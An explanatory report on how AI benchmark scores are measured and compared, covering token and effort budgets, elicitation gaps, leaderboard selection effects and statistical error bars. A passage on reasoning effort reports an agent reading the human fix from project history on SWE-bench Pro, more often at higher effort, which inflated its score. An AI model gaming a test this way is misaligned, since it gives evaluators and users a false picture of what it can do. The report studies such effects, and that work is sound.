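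These limits are very small by current standards, and every cut-off reply counted as wrong, so the rankings at small budgets partly reflect how briefly each model answers. On GPQA Diamond, the smallest model, Llama-3-8B, led at 512 tokens with 21.2%, below the score expected from guessing. At 4,096 tokens, Qwen3-32B still ran out of space on 59.7% of those questions. On the MATH-500 problems that all four models finished within 4,096 tokens, Qwen3-32B scored highest.

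### Reasoning effort

Most developers let users choose a reasoning effort level but not an exact amount of reasoning. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon et al., 2026) tested eight recent models at several effort levels on four benchmarks. Higher effort often raised the total score, but not always. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 of 89 tasks at "high" and 73 at "xhigh". At "xhigh" it solved five tasks that it had failed at "high", but failed eight that it had solved.

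That drop is weak evidence that extra thinking did harm. Each agent task ran only once per setting, and when Sun and colleagues repeated runs on another benchmark, the number of tasks that models solved at lower effort but failed at higher effort was about what chance would produce. In an earlier and larger experiment with 2025 models such as o4-mini and Claude Opus 4.1, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) found that higher effort failed to improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons.

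Some of the gains from high effort come from finding existing solutions rather than from better problem-solving. In the original version of SWE-bench Pro, an agent could find the human programmer's fix in the project's history. GPT-5.6 Sol read the fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at "xhigh". After Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted network access, the model's score at "xhigh" fell from 77.3% to 59.1%.

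The same effort setting does not give two models the same amount of computation, because developers implement it differently. Some penalize long reasoning during training, for example, while others interrupt the model when it reaches a limit. The best setting also varies by model. In *Parthenon Law* (2026), which tested agents on ten legal tasks, GPT-5.5 improved from "medium" to "high" and got worse at "xhigh", whereas Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better at "medium" than at "high". Running both at "high" would therefore have favored GPT-5.5, although ten tasks are too few to show how general this pattern is.

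### Muse Spark's two scores

The first Muse Spark shows how much a model's mode can affect its published score. According to *Life After Llama*, Artificial Analysis measured 39.9% on Humanity's Last Exam for the model's ordinary "Thinking" mode, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 44.7% and GPT-5.4 at 41.6%. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports 58% for "Contemplating" mode, in which several agents work in parallel, refine their solutions and combine them into a final answer. Using the higher score for Muse Spark and leaving the other two unchanged would put it first, about 13 points ahead of Gemini.

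Extra computation may not account for the whole 18-point difference, because the two tests may have allowed different tools. In runs with tools, Meta's methodology allows a command line and a web browser, with four websites blocked, and the same protocol applies to Contemplating mode. Neither the methodology nor the text of Meta's announcement specifies whether the 58% came from a run with tools. If it did, and Artificial Analysis tested the model without tools, part of the gain came from web searches and calculations.

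The 58% is a legitimate score for a product that Meta was starting to offer its users. Unlike pass@k, it counts only the system's final answer. But the fair comparison is with products that also spend much more computation on each question, such as Gemini Deep Think and GPT Pro, which Meta names as rivals.

### Equal tokens, equal cost or each at its maximum

A ranking of two models means something different depending on whether evaluators give both the same number of tokens, spend the same amount of money on each, or let each run at its maximum.

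Ranking models at equal token budgets shows which ones achieve more with the same amount of text. McFadyen and colleagues recommend tracking progress between model generations at matched budgets over a wide range. Equal token budgets are only roughly comparable because models divide text into tokens differently and larger models usually do more computation per token. Launch tables rarely use equal budgets. On Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum effort scored 53 and Muse Spark scored 52, but Opus used about 158 million tokens and Muse Spark about 59 million.

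Ranking models at equal cost shows which one performs better for a given sum, and the order can differ from the ranking at equal tokens. Suppose that in the invented example A costs $10 per million tokens and B costs $1. For $10, A can use 1 million tokens and scores 46%, while B can use 10 million and scores 52%. B now ranks higher, although A led when both had 1 million tokens. Real price gaps can be even larger. In September 2025, a million input tokens cost $15 for Claude Opus 4.1 and $0.10 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. A ranking by cost can also become outdated when a developer changes its prices.

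A related measure is the cost per solved task. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) defines it for a single problem as

cost of one attempt / probability of success

which is the expected cost of trying until the model succeeds. On ScienceAgentBench, a test of data analysis, Kapoor and colleagues found that o4-mini scored 27% at about a fifth of the cost of GPT-5, which scored 30%. Dividing total cost by the number of solved tasks makes o4-mini about 4.5 times cheaper per success.

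The average cost per solved task can mislead if a model can't solve some tasks at all. If the two models that score 40% at pass@1 both cost $1 per attempt, each costs $2.50 per solved task on average. For the variable model, $2.50 is also the expected cost of solving any particular task. The consistent model solves 40% of the tasks for $1 each and would never solve the rest, however much the user spent.

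AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, based on joint work with the security company Irregular, shows that the cost per solved task first falls and then rises as the budget grows. With a small budget almost every attempt fails, and with a very large one the evaluator pays to prolong attempts that have already gone wrong. A fair comparison of cost per solved task would run each model at the budget where that cost is lowest.

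Low effort does not always use the fewest tokens per solved task. In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 used 13,274 at low effort, 9,741 at medium and 11,652 at high, including those used on failures. On tasks that a model can solve at every setting, however, high effort mostly wastes money. Sun and colleagues found that the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest on such tasks. Compared with always using the highest effort, starting at the lowest and retrying at the highest only after a failure raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate on Terminal-Bench from 83.0% to 88.6% and cut the cost by 17.4%. This approach needs a reliable check on each answer, so it has the same advantage as the AISI runs with feedback.

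When each model runs at its maximum setting, the ranking shows which one can achieve the most if money and time hardly matter. This comparison matters to a government worried about well-funded attackers, or a company with one very valuable problem to solve. But a model's score at the highest setting its developer offers may be well below what it could reach with more tokens or more attempts. If scores are still rising at the largest budgets tested, the ranking applies only up to those budgets.

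Readers of published scores often cannot tell which kind of comparison they are looking at. McFadyen and colleagues collected 61 sources, including developers' announcements, system cards and leaderboards, that reported results on the benchmarks in their study. Forty-two gave no token limit, and 34 omitted the number of independent attempts the model made at each task.

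## Elicitation effort, and whether to compare equal or best setups

Elicitation effort is the work of choosing the harness, prompt, reasoning effort and token budget for one model before a scored run. It is separate from the setup that results. An evaluator who downloads an elaborate harness and allows 10 million tokens per task has used a large budget but made almost no elicitation effort. Another evaluator might make a large effort, spending three weeks on trial runs, and end up adding only two sentences to the prompt.

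### What the difference between two scores contains

A measured score has three parts:

measured score = attainable score − elicitation gap + error

The attainable score is the average that the model would reach over many runs in the best setup anyone could find for it, with a given set of tools and a given budget. (Without those limits there may be no definite maximum, since scores on some benchmarks were still rising at the largest budgets AISI tried.) The error is the luck of a particular run. Writing S for the measured score, C for the attainable score, G for the gap and E for the error, A's lead over B is

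S(A) − S(B) = [C(A) − C(B)] − [G(A) − G(B)] + [E(A) − E(B)]

Readers of a ranking want to know the first bracket of the formula, but a table of scores shows only the total. In the earlier example, the evaluator tuned the setup only for A, which scored 70% with almost no gap, while B scored 64% with a ten-point gap. Ignoring chance, the formula gives (70 − 74) − (0 − 10) = 6, so A appears six points ahead although B is four points better.

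A model's benchmark score may fall short of what it could reach with better elicitation. If this gap is the same for two models, it does not affect the difference between their scores, however large it is. Unequal gaps are harder to deal with than random error, because extra tasks and repeated runs reduce only random error. Equal effort does not guarantee equal gaps, since one model may work well with the first prompt an evaluator tries while another needs weeks of adjustment.

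Nobody can observe an elicitation gap directly. An improvement from a better setup shows that the earlier gap was at least as large as the improvement. If nobody has found a better setup, the gap may be small, or nobody may have looked very hard.

### How large the gaps are

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared a simple setup with the best public one. Their simple setup gave the model a command line, Python and a file editor, with a limit of 50 messages and 2 million tokens per task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with this setup, while the best entry on the public leaderboard known to use the same model solved 62.2%.

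Better tuning explains only part of this 29-point difference. According to Pimpale and colleagues, the best harnesses typically give the model more tools or more computation, for instance by generating several solutions and picking one. Many also have prompts written for the benchmark, with separate stages for finding the bug, writing tests and retrying. The elicitation gap would have been smaller if tools and computation had been held fixed. The leaderboard entry was also the best of many, so luck may have raised its score slightly, though by a few points at most on 500 tasks.

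The difference was smaller on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks. Pimpale and colleagues forecast that by January 2026 the best models would score 55% there with little elicitation and 66% with the best available. Their forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were 54% and 87%. They think the difference was smaller on Cybench because far fewer people had worked on elicitation for it, not because simple setups were nearly good enough.

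A gap measured on one model is also a poor guide to the gap on later models. Pimpale and colleagues expected agents in a simple harness to reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified only in January 2028, almost two years after agents in the best harnesses. But in Liu and Han's 2026 experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 already scored 93.1% with only a command line.

METR is unusually open about how much elicitation effort each model received. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) estimates METR's "time horizon" for a series of models, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. The team spent two to three engineer-weeks on elicitation for o1 and about as long on the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The other models got the same harnesses with at most minor changes.

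Most models ran in a basic loop called Modular, in which the model issues one command at a time. METR gave o1 a different harness, Triframe, because o1 seemed to struggle with using tools and responding to their output. At each step in Triframe, the model writes a plan and proposes six commands, three based on the plan and three not. It then scores all six twice, and the harness runs the one with the highest average. So o1 received more engineering time than most models and used more computation per step.

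Some of the elicitation work on one model may carry over to others. On HCAST, the largest of METR's three task sets, the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 38% of the time and GPT-4o 30%, both in Modular. If METR shaped Modular around Sonnet during those weeks, part of Sonnet's eight-point lead may be due to tuning. The updated Sonnet scored 46% in the same harness without weeks of separate work, so either the earlier work helped it or the model had improved enough not to need it.

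Kwa and colleagues call their results "a reasonable lower bound" on what the models can do. This is a sensible way to read any single result, but two lower bounds do not show which model is better. If the lower bound is 40-minute tasks for one model and 30-minute tasks for another, the second may still be the better model.

Academic papers usually give readers too little information to estimate a gap. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited 18,574 papers that test language models in medicine, law, programming and other fields, with full text for 4,766 of them. Of 524 papers on models with a reasoning mode, 21.2% disclosed whether it was on. Only 5.6% of the papers on models that could use tools disclosed whether the models had access to any. Just 36 of 3,052 papers reported every setting that applied to the model they tested.

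The audit's better-known "publication elicitation gap" is the distance between the model a paper tested and the best model available at the time, on an index that Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. It falls to 3.52 points among the 746 papers that report when the tests took place. For most of the others, Gringras and Salahshoor had to assume a date. These figures show that researchers often test outdated or cheaper models, but not how much better the same model could have done in another setup.

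Gringras and Salahshoor also illustrate how small losses multiply. If nine setup choices each preserve 95% of a model's performance, and their effects are independent, the model scores 63% (0.95⁹) of what it could have. Their own example falls from a published 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified to 9.9% in nine steps. Six of those steps are estimates, and the other three also involve a switch to an older model, so the example doesn't measure the gap for a single model.

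### Choosing the best of many runs

A search over setups can also make a score too high. Suppose a developer tries ten setups that would each average 60% over many runs, with single runs varying around that average with a standard deviation of 2 points. The developer runs each setup once and publishes the highest score. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the best of ten will on average be 1.54 standard deviations above 60%, so the developer can expect to publish about 63%. An equally capable model tested with only one such setup will, on average, appear about three points behind.

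The inflation increases with the number of setups, but more and more slowly:

| Equally good setups tried | Expected inflation of the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 1.1 points |
| 5 | 2.3 points |
| 10 | 3.1 points |
| 20 | 3.7 points |
| 50 | 4.5 points |

In practice some setups are better than others, so part of the winning setup's advantage is real. Suppose the true averages of the ten setups also vary with a standard deviation of 2 points. We should then expect the highest observed score to be about 4.4 points above the average, and about half of that advantage to remain if the developer reruns the winning setup.

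Rerunning the chosen setup removes the luck of the first run, but not the advantage of a setup that happens to suit those particular tasks. Removing that advantage requires tuning on one set of tasks and scoring on another, as METR did by developing its harnesses on tasks that were not part of HCAST.

When a developer tunes only its own model, the tuning narrows that model's elicitation gap but not the rival's. If the developer then publishes the best run from the tuning instead of a fresh one, its model's score also includes some luck that the rival's score doesn't.

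### Private tests on the Chatbot Arena

The best-known dispute about this kind of selection concerns Chatbot Arena, where users see two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings, and a model rated 50 points above another should win about 57% of their contests. Developers could also test unreleased models there under aliases.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, counted 27 private variants from Meta in March 2025, just before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google between January and March. A developer could compare the private ratings and release only the best variant. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 variants raised the best rating by about 50 points. (Elsewhere the paper puts the gain at about 100 points for ten variants.)

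The researchers also submitted the same model to the leaderboard twice. The copies were rated 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two variants of a larger model were rated 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, a developer with its own models on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that one of those models seemed to appear in few contests.

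LMArena's operators rejected much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. They pointed out that the simulated gain depends on how much the variants' ratings vary, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. They estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrived. They also noted that the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, and that any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for.

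Fresh votes remove the effect of luck. The identical copies had margins of error of about 20 points, which would mean a standard error of about 10 if these were the usual 95% intervals. The best-scoring of 27 equally good variants would then start about 20 points too high and fall back as new votes came in. But if the variants really differ, a developer who tests 27 may find one that voters consistently prefer, and it will keep most of its lead. LMArena considers this useful because it helps developers find their best models, but the practice still favors developers who test many variants over those who test one.

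LMArena first replied that it publishes only the score of the model a developer releases. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, was disappointed that this missed the paper's point. A developer can still select among variants by looking at their private scores before deciding which one to release. LMArena later promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the released model's rating as provisional until the model had received 2,000 votes after its release.

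A developer may also test a different version of a model from the one it releases, as Meta did with Llama 4. In its launch announcement, which Willison quotes, Meta credited an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick with a rating of 1417. LMArena added the downloadable version after users raised questions. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that this version ranked 32nd on April 12, but cautions that the differences between ratings are often marginal.

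In a statement that Willison reproduces, LMArena wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Meta had disclosed that the version was experimental, but many readers would have taken 1417 as the rating of the model they could download. Meta went beyond elicitation by customizing the model itself and not just the setup around it. LMArena changed its rules, and its September policy (LMArena, 2025) restricts the leaderboard to generally available models.

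Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he said the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

### The case for a shared setup

In a shared-setup comparison, every model gets the same harness, tools, budget and scoring. The main argument for it is that any difference in scores must then come from the models or from chance. Nobody can gain an advantage by spending more on tuning, and other evaluators can repeat the test. A shared setup is also cheaper, since the evaluator maintains only one harness.

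The main objection to comparing models in equal setups is that no setup is neutral, because a harness's tools and formats may suit the models its developers had in mind. A different model ranked first in each of the three harnesses that Starace tested on GAIA. MiniMax's M2 scored 23 points lower on one benchmark when run through a widely used interface that could not pass its earlier reasoning back to it.

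A shared setup equalizes the conditions but not the elicitation gaps. The model that leads may be more capable, or the setup may suit it better. If an evaluator spent weeks developing the shared setup with one of the models, the elicitation effort was unequal too.

Evaluators can partly address this by testing both models in several shared setups. A lead that holds in all of them is stronger evidence of a better model than a lead in just one. If the leader changes, the models' order depends on the setup, which a single test would not have shown.

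### The case for best setups

A best-setup comparison gives each model the setup that suits it best, which is closer to what many customers get. A programmer who pays for Claude may use it in Claude Code, and one who pays for GPT may use it in Codex, so testing both models in an unfamiliar harness could understate what either programmer can do. Best setups are also necessary for judging how dangerous a model is, because a determined attacker will replace a weak harness with a better one.

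However, best-setup comparisons reward whoever can do the most tuning. Suppose two models could both reach 70%, and both start with an elicitation gap of 16 points that halves with every two weeks of work. A developer that spends eight weeks on its model gets 69%, while one that spends two weeks gets 62%, so one model appears seven points better even though they are equally capable. The difference can be greater in a launch table, because developers have little reason to spend weeks tuning a competitor's model. Meta has also warned that its tools and prompts may not suit its rivals' models.

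Whether this advantage is unfair depends on what customers receive. If the first developer puts its tuned harness into its product, its customers get better results, and a ranking of products should count that. A prompt that only helps with the format of one benchmark's tasks does not help them. Readers can rarely tell from published scores how much each kind of tuning contributed.

The choice between shared and best setups does not always affect the ranking. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, the top five models finished in the same order either way.

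### Choosing the setup to fit the claim

OpenAI proposed in its May 2026 playbook that evaluators should choose a setup according to the claim they want to support:

| Claim | Setup |
|---|---|
| A system can do a certain kind of task | The strongest credible setup, with the harness, tools and budget that a capable user would have |
| System A outperforms system B | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with either one shared harness or a fixed set of harnesses chosen in advance |
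| A system's safeguards hold | The strongest credible attack, within a stated budget |

For the first kind of claim, OpenAI regards avoidable under-elicitation as a measurement failure. If each system had its own optimized setup, OpenAI recommends that the report label the result a comparison of systems or of performance under strong elicitation. It says that a harness optimized for each task and system would be the ideal way to elicit the best performance, but is currently impractical.

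Testing every model in the same fixed set of harnesses combines some of the advantages of both approaches. Each model gets the same number of chances, and several of them, to run in a harness that suits it. Choosing the set in advance also stops an evaluator from adding harnesses until a favored model wins. If the evaluator reports each model's best result, luck inflates all the scores, but by roughly similar amounts.

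OpenAI cites METR's time horizons as a good example of a fixed setup. Within each batch of estimates, METR uses one set of tasks, one scoring method and a small set of reusable harnesses. When it expanded the tasks and switched evaluation software, it announced the change and retested models instead of placing new results beside old ones.

Such re-runs are possible only while the models remain available. By the time of METR's 2025 paper, OpenAI had withdrawn the original GPT-3 and two versions of GPT-3.5, so Kwa and colleagues tested substitutes that OpenAI advertised as equivalent. Even METR did not use an identical setup for every model, since it used a separate harness for o1.

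A post in Epoch AI's newsletter, written in a personal capacity, reaches a similar conclusion. It argues that a standard harness such as mini-SWE-agent is usually enough for comparing models, but that measuring the limits of current AI requires leading products such as Claude Code. It expresses more concern than OpenAI about tuning a harness for each model, because this "risks hill-climbing on the evaluation". The evaluator keeps whichever changes raise the score on that particular test, which inflates the score in the same way as choosing the best of many runs.

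OpenAI has a commercial interest in how evaluators follow its advice on testing its models. It asks evaluators measuring capabilities to use Codex, its own coding harness, as a "common floor" for OpenAI models. This is reasonable up to a point, because customers are likely to use the models through Codex and evaluators can still try something stronger. OpenAI also gives evaluators guidance on getting the best performance from its models. This should reduce the models' elicitation gaps, but it could bias a ranking in their favor if other developers offer less help.

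The playbook's other suggestion for Codex is more questionable. OpenAI names Codex CLI, the command-line version, as an example of an open-source harness that could provide the same tools and control loop for different developers' models. Being open source does not make a harness equally suitable for every model. When Zhang and colleagues tested MiniMax M3, it completed about half as many software repairs in Codex CLI as in OpenCode. An evaluator who used only Codex CLI would have missed this difference while still following OpenAI's rule for a controlled comparison. Running every model in harnesses from several developers would also follow the rule and would reduce this risk.

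## When a lead is larger than chance

A model can outscore another by luck even on the same benchmark with the same setup. A benchmark contains only some of the tasks its creators could have written, and a different selection might have favored the other model. A model can also solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Averaging scores over several runs reduces the luck in a model's answers, but not the luck in the choice of tasks.

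### The error in a single score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger, imaginary pool of similar tasks. The quantity of interest is the score the model would get on the whole pool. If a model attempts n unrelated tasks once each and solves a share p of them, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

The range within 1.96 standard errors of the measured score will contain the pool score about 95% of the time. Halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks.

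This formula covers both kinds of luck. If the model attempts every task K times and the evaluator averages the results, the squared standard error becomes

(variance between tasks + variance between runs / K) / n

Miller considers a case where the model's chance of success is spread evenly across tasks, from 0 to 100%. Making two attempts per task instead of one cuts the squared error by a third, and making four cuts it by half. Extra attempts can never cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of tasks.

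Lowering the temperature to make answers more predictable is a poor substitute for repeated runs. At a temperature of zero, a model that had a 60% chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly will always get it right, and a model that had a 40% chance will always get it wrong. This removes the variance between runs, but in Miller's example it triples the variance between questions.

### The DeepSWE launch scores

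The highest of the four DeepSWE launch scores in September was Muse Spark 1.3's 75.4%, and the lowest was Claude Fable 5.1's 67.4%. With the 113 tasks listed on the benchmark's own page, Datacurve's *DeepSWE*, the standard error for Muse Spark is √(0.754 × 0.246 / 113), or 4.1 points. For Fable 5.1 it is 4.4 points. If the two scores are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(4.1² + 4.4²) = 6.0 points

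Muse Spark's lead of 8 points is 1.3 times its standard error, and two equally good models would differ by at least that much about 18% of the time. The 95% interval for the lead runs from about −4 to +20 points. Because this interval includes zero, even the widest gap among the four scores is not significant by the usual convention. The result doesn't show that the models are equally good either, since the interval also includes a lead of 15 points. The top three models are within 1.7 points of each other, and a benchmark would need roughly 5,000 tasks for a lead that small to be significant.

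This calculation assumes one attempt per task, but Anthropic averaged five trials and Datacurve's leaderboard averages four. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) finds that about half the variance in models' results on individual tasks tends to come from the tasks and half from the runs. If that holds for DeepSWE and both scores average four runs, the standard error of the difference falls to 4.7 points. With unlimited runs it would be 4.2, and the lead would have to exceed 8.3 points to be significant.

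Attempts at the same task are not independent of each other, so treating four attempts at 113 tasks as 452 separate tasks would wrongly halve the standard error of each score to about 2 points.

When models solve some tasks and fail others, the usual statistics apply, even if nobody can solve the tasks by guessing. Some evaluators may think that small benchmarks are good enough for agents because hard software tasks can't be guessed. Wang accepts this for extreme cases, such as a model solving a famous open problem, where a single success is informative.

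Most published scores have no error bar, according to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluation results. The error bars that are published can mean different things. Datacurve's *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026), a June update, gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 70% ± 4 and Kimi K2.7 Code 31% ± 1. Epoch AI describes these margins as run-to-run intervals, so they show how much a score might change if the model attempted the same 113 tasks again. Under Wang's pattern, the choice of tasks alone would give Kimi a margin of about ± 6. On Princeton HAL's *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, a leaderboard for a smaller version of SWE-bench Verified, the "confidence intervals" are the lowest and highest scores across runs.

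A margin of error that reflects only variation between runs is enough for someone who cares only about the tasks in the benchmark. Wang argues that most readers want to know about the underlying ability, and that this margin is too narrow for that purpose.

### How much scores vary between runs

Scores on small mathematics tests are especially unstable. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine small open models 20 times each, changing only the random seed. The seed is the number that determines the random choices in a model's answers. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs, with scores varying most on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. AIME 2024 has 30 questions and AMC 2023 has 40, so one answer changes the score by 3.3 points on the first and 2.5 on the second.

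Researchers have reported improvements that did not hold up because their tests were too small to measure the differences reliably. The OpenRS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points from further training. When Hochlehnert and colleagues averaged ten runs, the three OpenRS models scored between 28.9% and 31.3% on AIME 2024, while their starting model scored 28.7%. DeepScaleR, which was trained from the same model, did improve significantly, to 37.0%. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on tests this small.

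Scores on larger benchmarks vary less between runs, but a single run can still be misleading. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three open models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, in two harnesses and at two temperatures. They repeated each of the 12 combinations ten times, making 60,000 attempts in total. The standard deviation between runs was typically 1.5 points, and the best and worst of a combination's ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

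Setting the temperature to zero did not make the runs identical, because small rounding differences in the computation can still change a word. On one task, two zero-temperature runs of Qwen3-32B produced the same first 93 tokens of reasoning. Then one searched a single file and the other a whole directory, and only the run that searched the directory fixed the bug. Zero temperature also lowered one model's average score from 31.4% to 20.4%.

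Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that an evaluator needs about nine runs of each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 2-point difference, and 36 runs for a 1-point difference. These figures account only for random variation between runs on a fixed set of 500 tasks.

An average over many tasks hides larger swings between runs on individual tasks. On an expense-reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a Qwen model scored 0.80 on one run and 0.10 on another, while a Gemini model scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70.

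At Princeton, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models on GAIA and on τ-bench, a customer-service simulation, with five runs per task. Their measure of outcome consistency is the average over all tasks of

(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of the five attempts that succeeded. A task counts as 1 if all five attempts had the same result, 0.36 if one differed from the other four, and 0.04 if they split three to two. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that consistency remains low even in the newest models, and that smaller models are often as consistent as larger ones or more so. They used only one harness per benchmark, so the result might differ in others.

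Google's models have become somewhat more consistent. The study's dashboard, run by Princeton HAL, lists consistency scores on GAIA of 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.83 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. An agent would score 0.83 if all five of its attempts agreed on about 73% of tasks and one attempt differed from the other four on each of the rest.

The consistency figure also shows how much extra runs can help, because (2p − 1)² equals 1 − 4p(1 − p), and p(1 − p) is the variance between runs. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, which solved 76.2% of GAIA's 165 tasks, variance between runs accounts for roughly 30% of the total. A single run has a standard error of 3.3 points, and unlimited runs would reduce it only to about 2.8.

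Some benchmarks give very stable results. *DERELAB* (2026), a logical reasoning test that generates its own questions, tested eight models on 20 draws of questions from its easy level. About 95% of the variance in scores came from stable differences between models and test conditions, and the choice of draw did not systematically change the ranking. A percentage this high is easier to reach when the models' scores are far apart, so it is weaker evidence about two models with nearly equal scores.

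### Comparing two models task by task

The DeepSWE calculation treated the two scores as if they came from separate sets of tasks. When both models attempt the same tasks, an evaluator can remove much of the luck in the choice of tasks, because a hard task tends to lower both scores. Let dᵢ be A's score on task i minus B's, and let d̄ be the average of these differences, which is A's lead. The standard error of the lead is then

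√( Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² / (n(n − 1)) )

Suppose that A solves 85 of 113 tasks and B solves 76, close to the highest and lowest DeepSWE launch scores. These totals are compatible with very different results on individual tasks:

| | Both solve | Only A solves | Only B solves | Neither solves | Standard error of A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models that mostly succeed on the same tasks | 73 | 12 | 3 | 25 | 3.4 points |
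| Models that often succeed on different tasks | 60 | 25 | 16 | 12 | 5.6 points |

Tasks that both models solve, or that neither solves, do not help show which is better. In the top row, A wins 12 of the 15 tasks on which the models differ. Two equally good models would split 15 tasks at least that unevenly only about 3.5% of the time, so A's lead is significant. In the bottom row, A wins 25 of 41, and equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about 21% of the time. A leads by 8 points in both cases, so readers cannot tell from the totals in a launch table which one applies.

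Readers without task-level results can use a rule of thumb from Wang, who compared more than 100,000 pairs of models. On most benchmarks, the standard error of the difference in a task-by-task comparison is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. For DeepSWE, that standard error is about 4.2 points, so an 8-point lead would fall just short of statistical significance with one attempt per task.

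Comparing models task by task and averaging repeated runs helps much more than doing either alone. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that a typical pair of models scoring around 50% must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant if the evaluator compares only their totals from single runs. Either comparing task by task or averaging many runs reduces this to 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4. With both methods, an 8-point lead on DeepSWE could well be significant.

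Launch tables rarely include the per-task results needed for this, but some benchmark maintainers publish them. Stanford AIMS Lab's *DeepSWE* database has 36,289 results from 68 systems on the 113 tasks, so outsiders can compare those systems task by task. They cannot do the same with a developer's own measurements unless the developer also publishes its results for each task.

### Related tasks

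The standard error formula also assumes that tasks are unrelated. If ten questions are about the same passage, a model that misunderstands it may get all ten wrong, so the ten questions provide less information than ten unrelated ones. Miller corrects for this with clustered standard errors, which add a term for how strongly scores within a group are correlated.

Correcting for related questions can greatly increase the standard error. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. Miller found that the correction raised an Anthropic model's standard error on DROP from 0.44 to 1.34 points, so the test was only about as informative as 1,000 unrelated questions. The standard error nearly doubled on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. It rose by only 10% on RACE-H, another reading test.

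DeepSWE's 113 tasks come from 91 projects, so its correction is probably small. The correction matters more for SWE-bench, because all its tasks come from 12 projects and a model that knows one of them well may do better on many tasks at once.

### From scores to ranks

Ranking many models at once makes it more likely that at least one significant lead is due to chance. Eight models form 28 pairs. If all eight were equally good and an evaluator tested each pair at the usual 5% level, 1.4 pairs on average would show a significant lead by chance.

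*Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) calls the order of two models "statistically unresolved" if the interval for their difference includes zero. Its intervals are wide enough to hold for all pairs at once. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes how to turn such intervals into a range of possible ranks. A model's best possible rank is one more than the number of models that are significantly better, and its worst is the total number of models minus the number that are significantly worse.

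Datacurve's June leaderboard shows the effect. The ranges below come from the simple formula for independent scores. The last column uses a stricter threshold of about 3.1 standard errors instead of 1.96, which limits the chance of any false lead among the 28 pairs to about 5%.

| Model | Score | Possible ranks, each pair tested separately | Possible ranks, all pairs tested together |
|---|---|---|---|
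| Claude Fable 5 | 70% | 1–3 | 1–4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 67% | 1–3 | 1–4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59% | 1–4 | 1–4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 52% | 3–4 | 1–5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 37% | 5–7 | 4–7 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 31% | 5–7 | 5–7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30% | 5–7 | 5–7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12% | 8 | 8 |

The results clearly separate the top three models from the bottom four, but they do not establish which model is best. Comparing the models task by task would narrow the ranges, as would accounting for the four runs behind each score. No two of the four September launch scores differ significantly, so each of those models could rank anywhere from first to fourth.

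Testing each pair separately is adequate for a reader who chose two models before seeing the results. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) explains that separate tests are unreliable for a reader who picks a model, such as the winner, after seeing the table. That reader needs the wider ranges, which are valid whichever models the reader picks.

### Setup differences come on top

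Anthropic advises doubting leads of less than 3 points on agent coding tests, because differences in infrastructure, such as hardware, add to the usual statistical margins, which it puts at 1 to 2 points. That threshold is too low for a small benchmark. Terminal-Bench 2.1 has only 89 tasks, so a model that scores 84% in a single run has a standard error of 3.9 points, even before accounting for differences in hardware.

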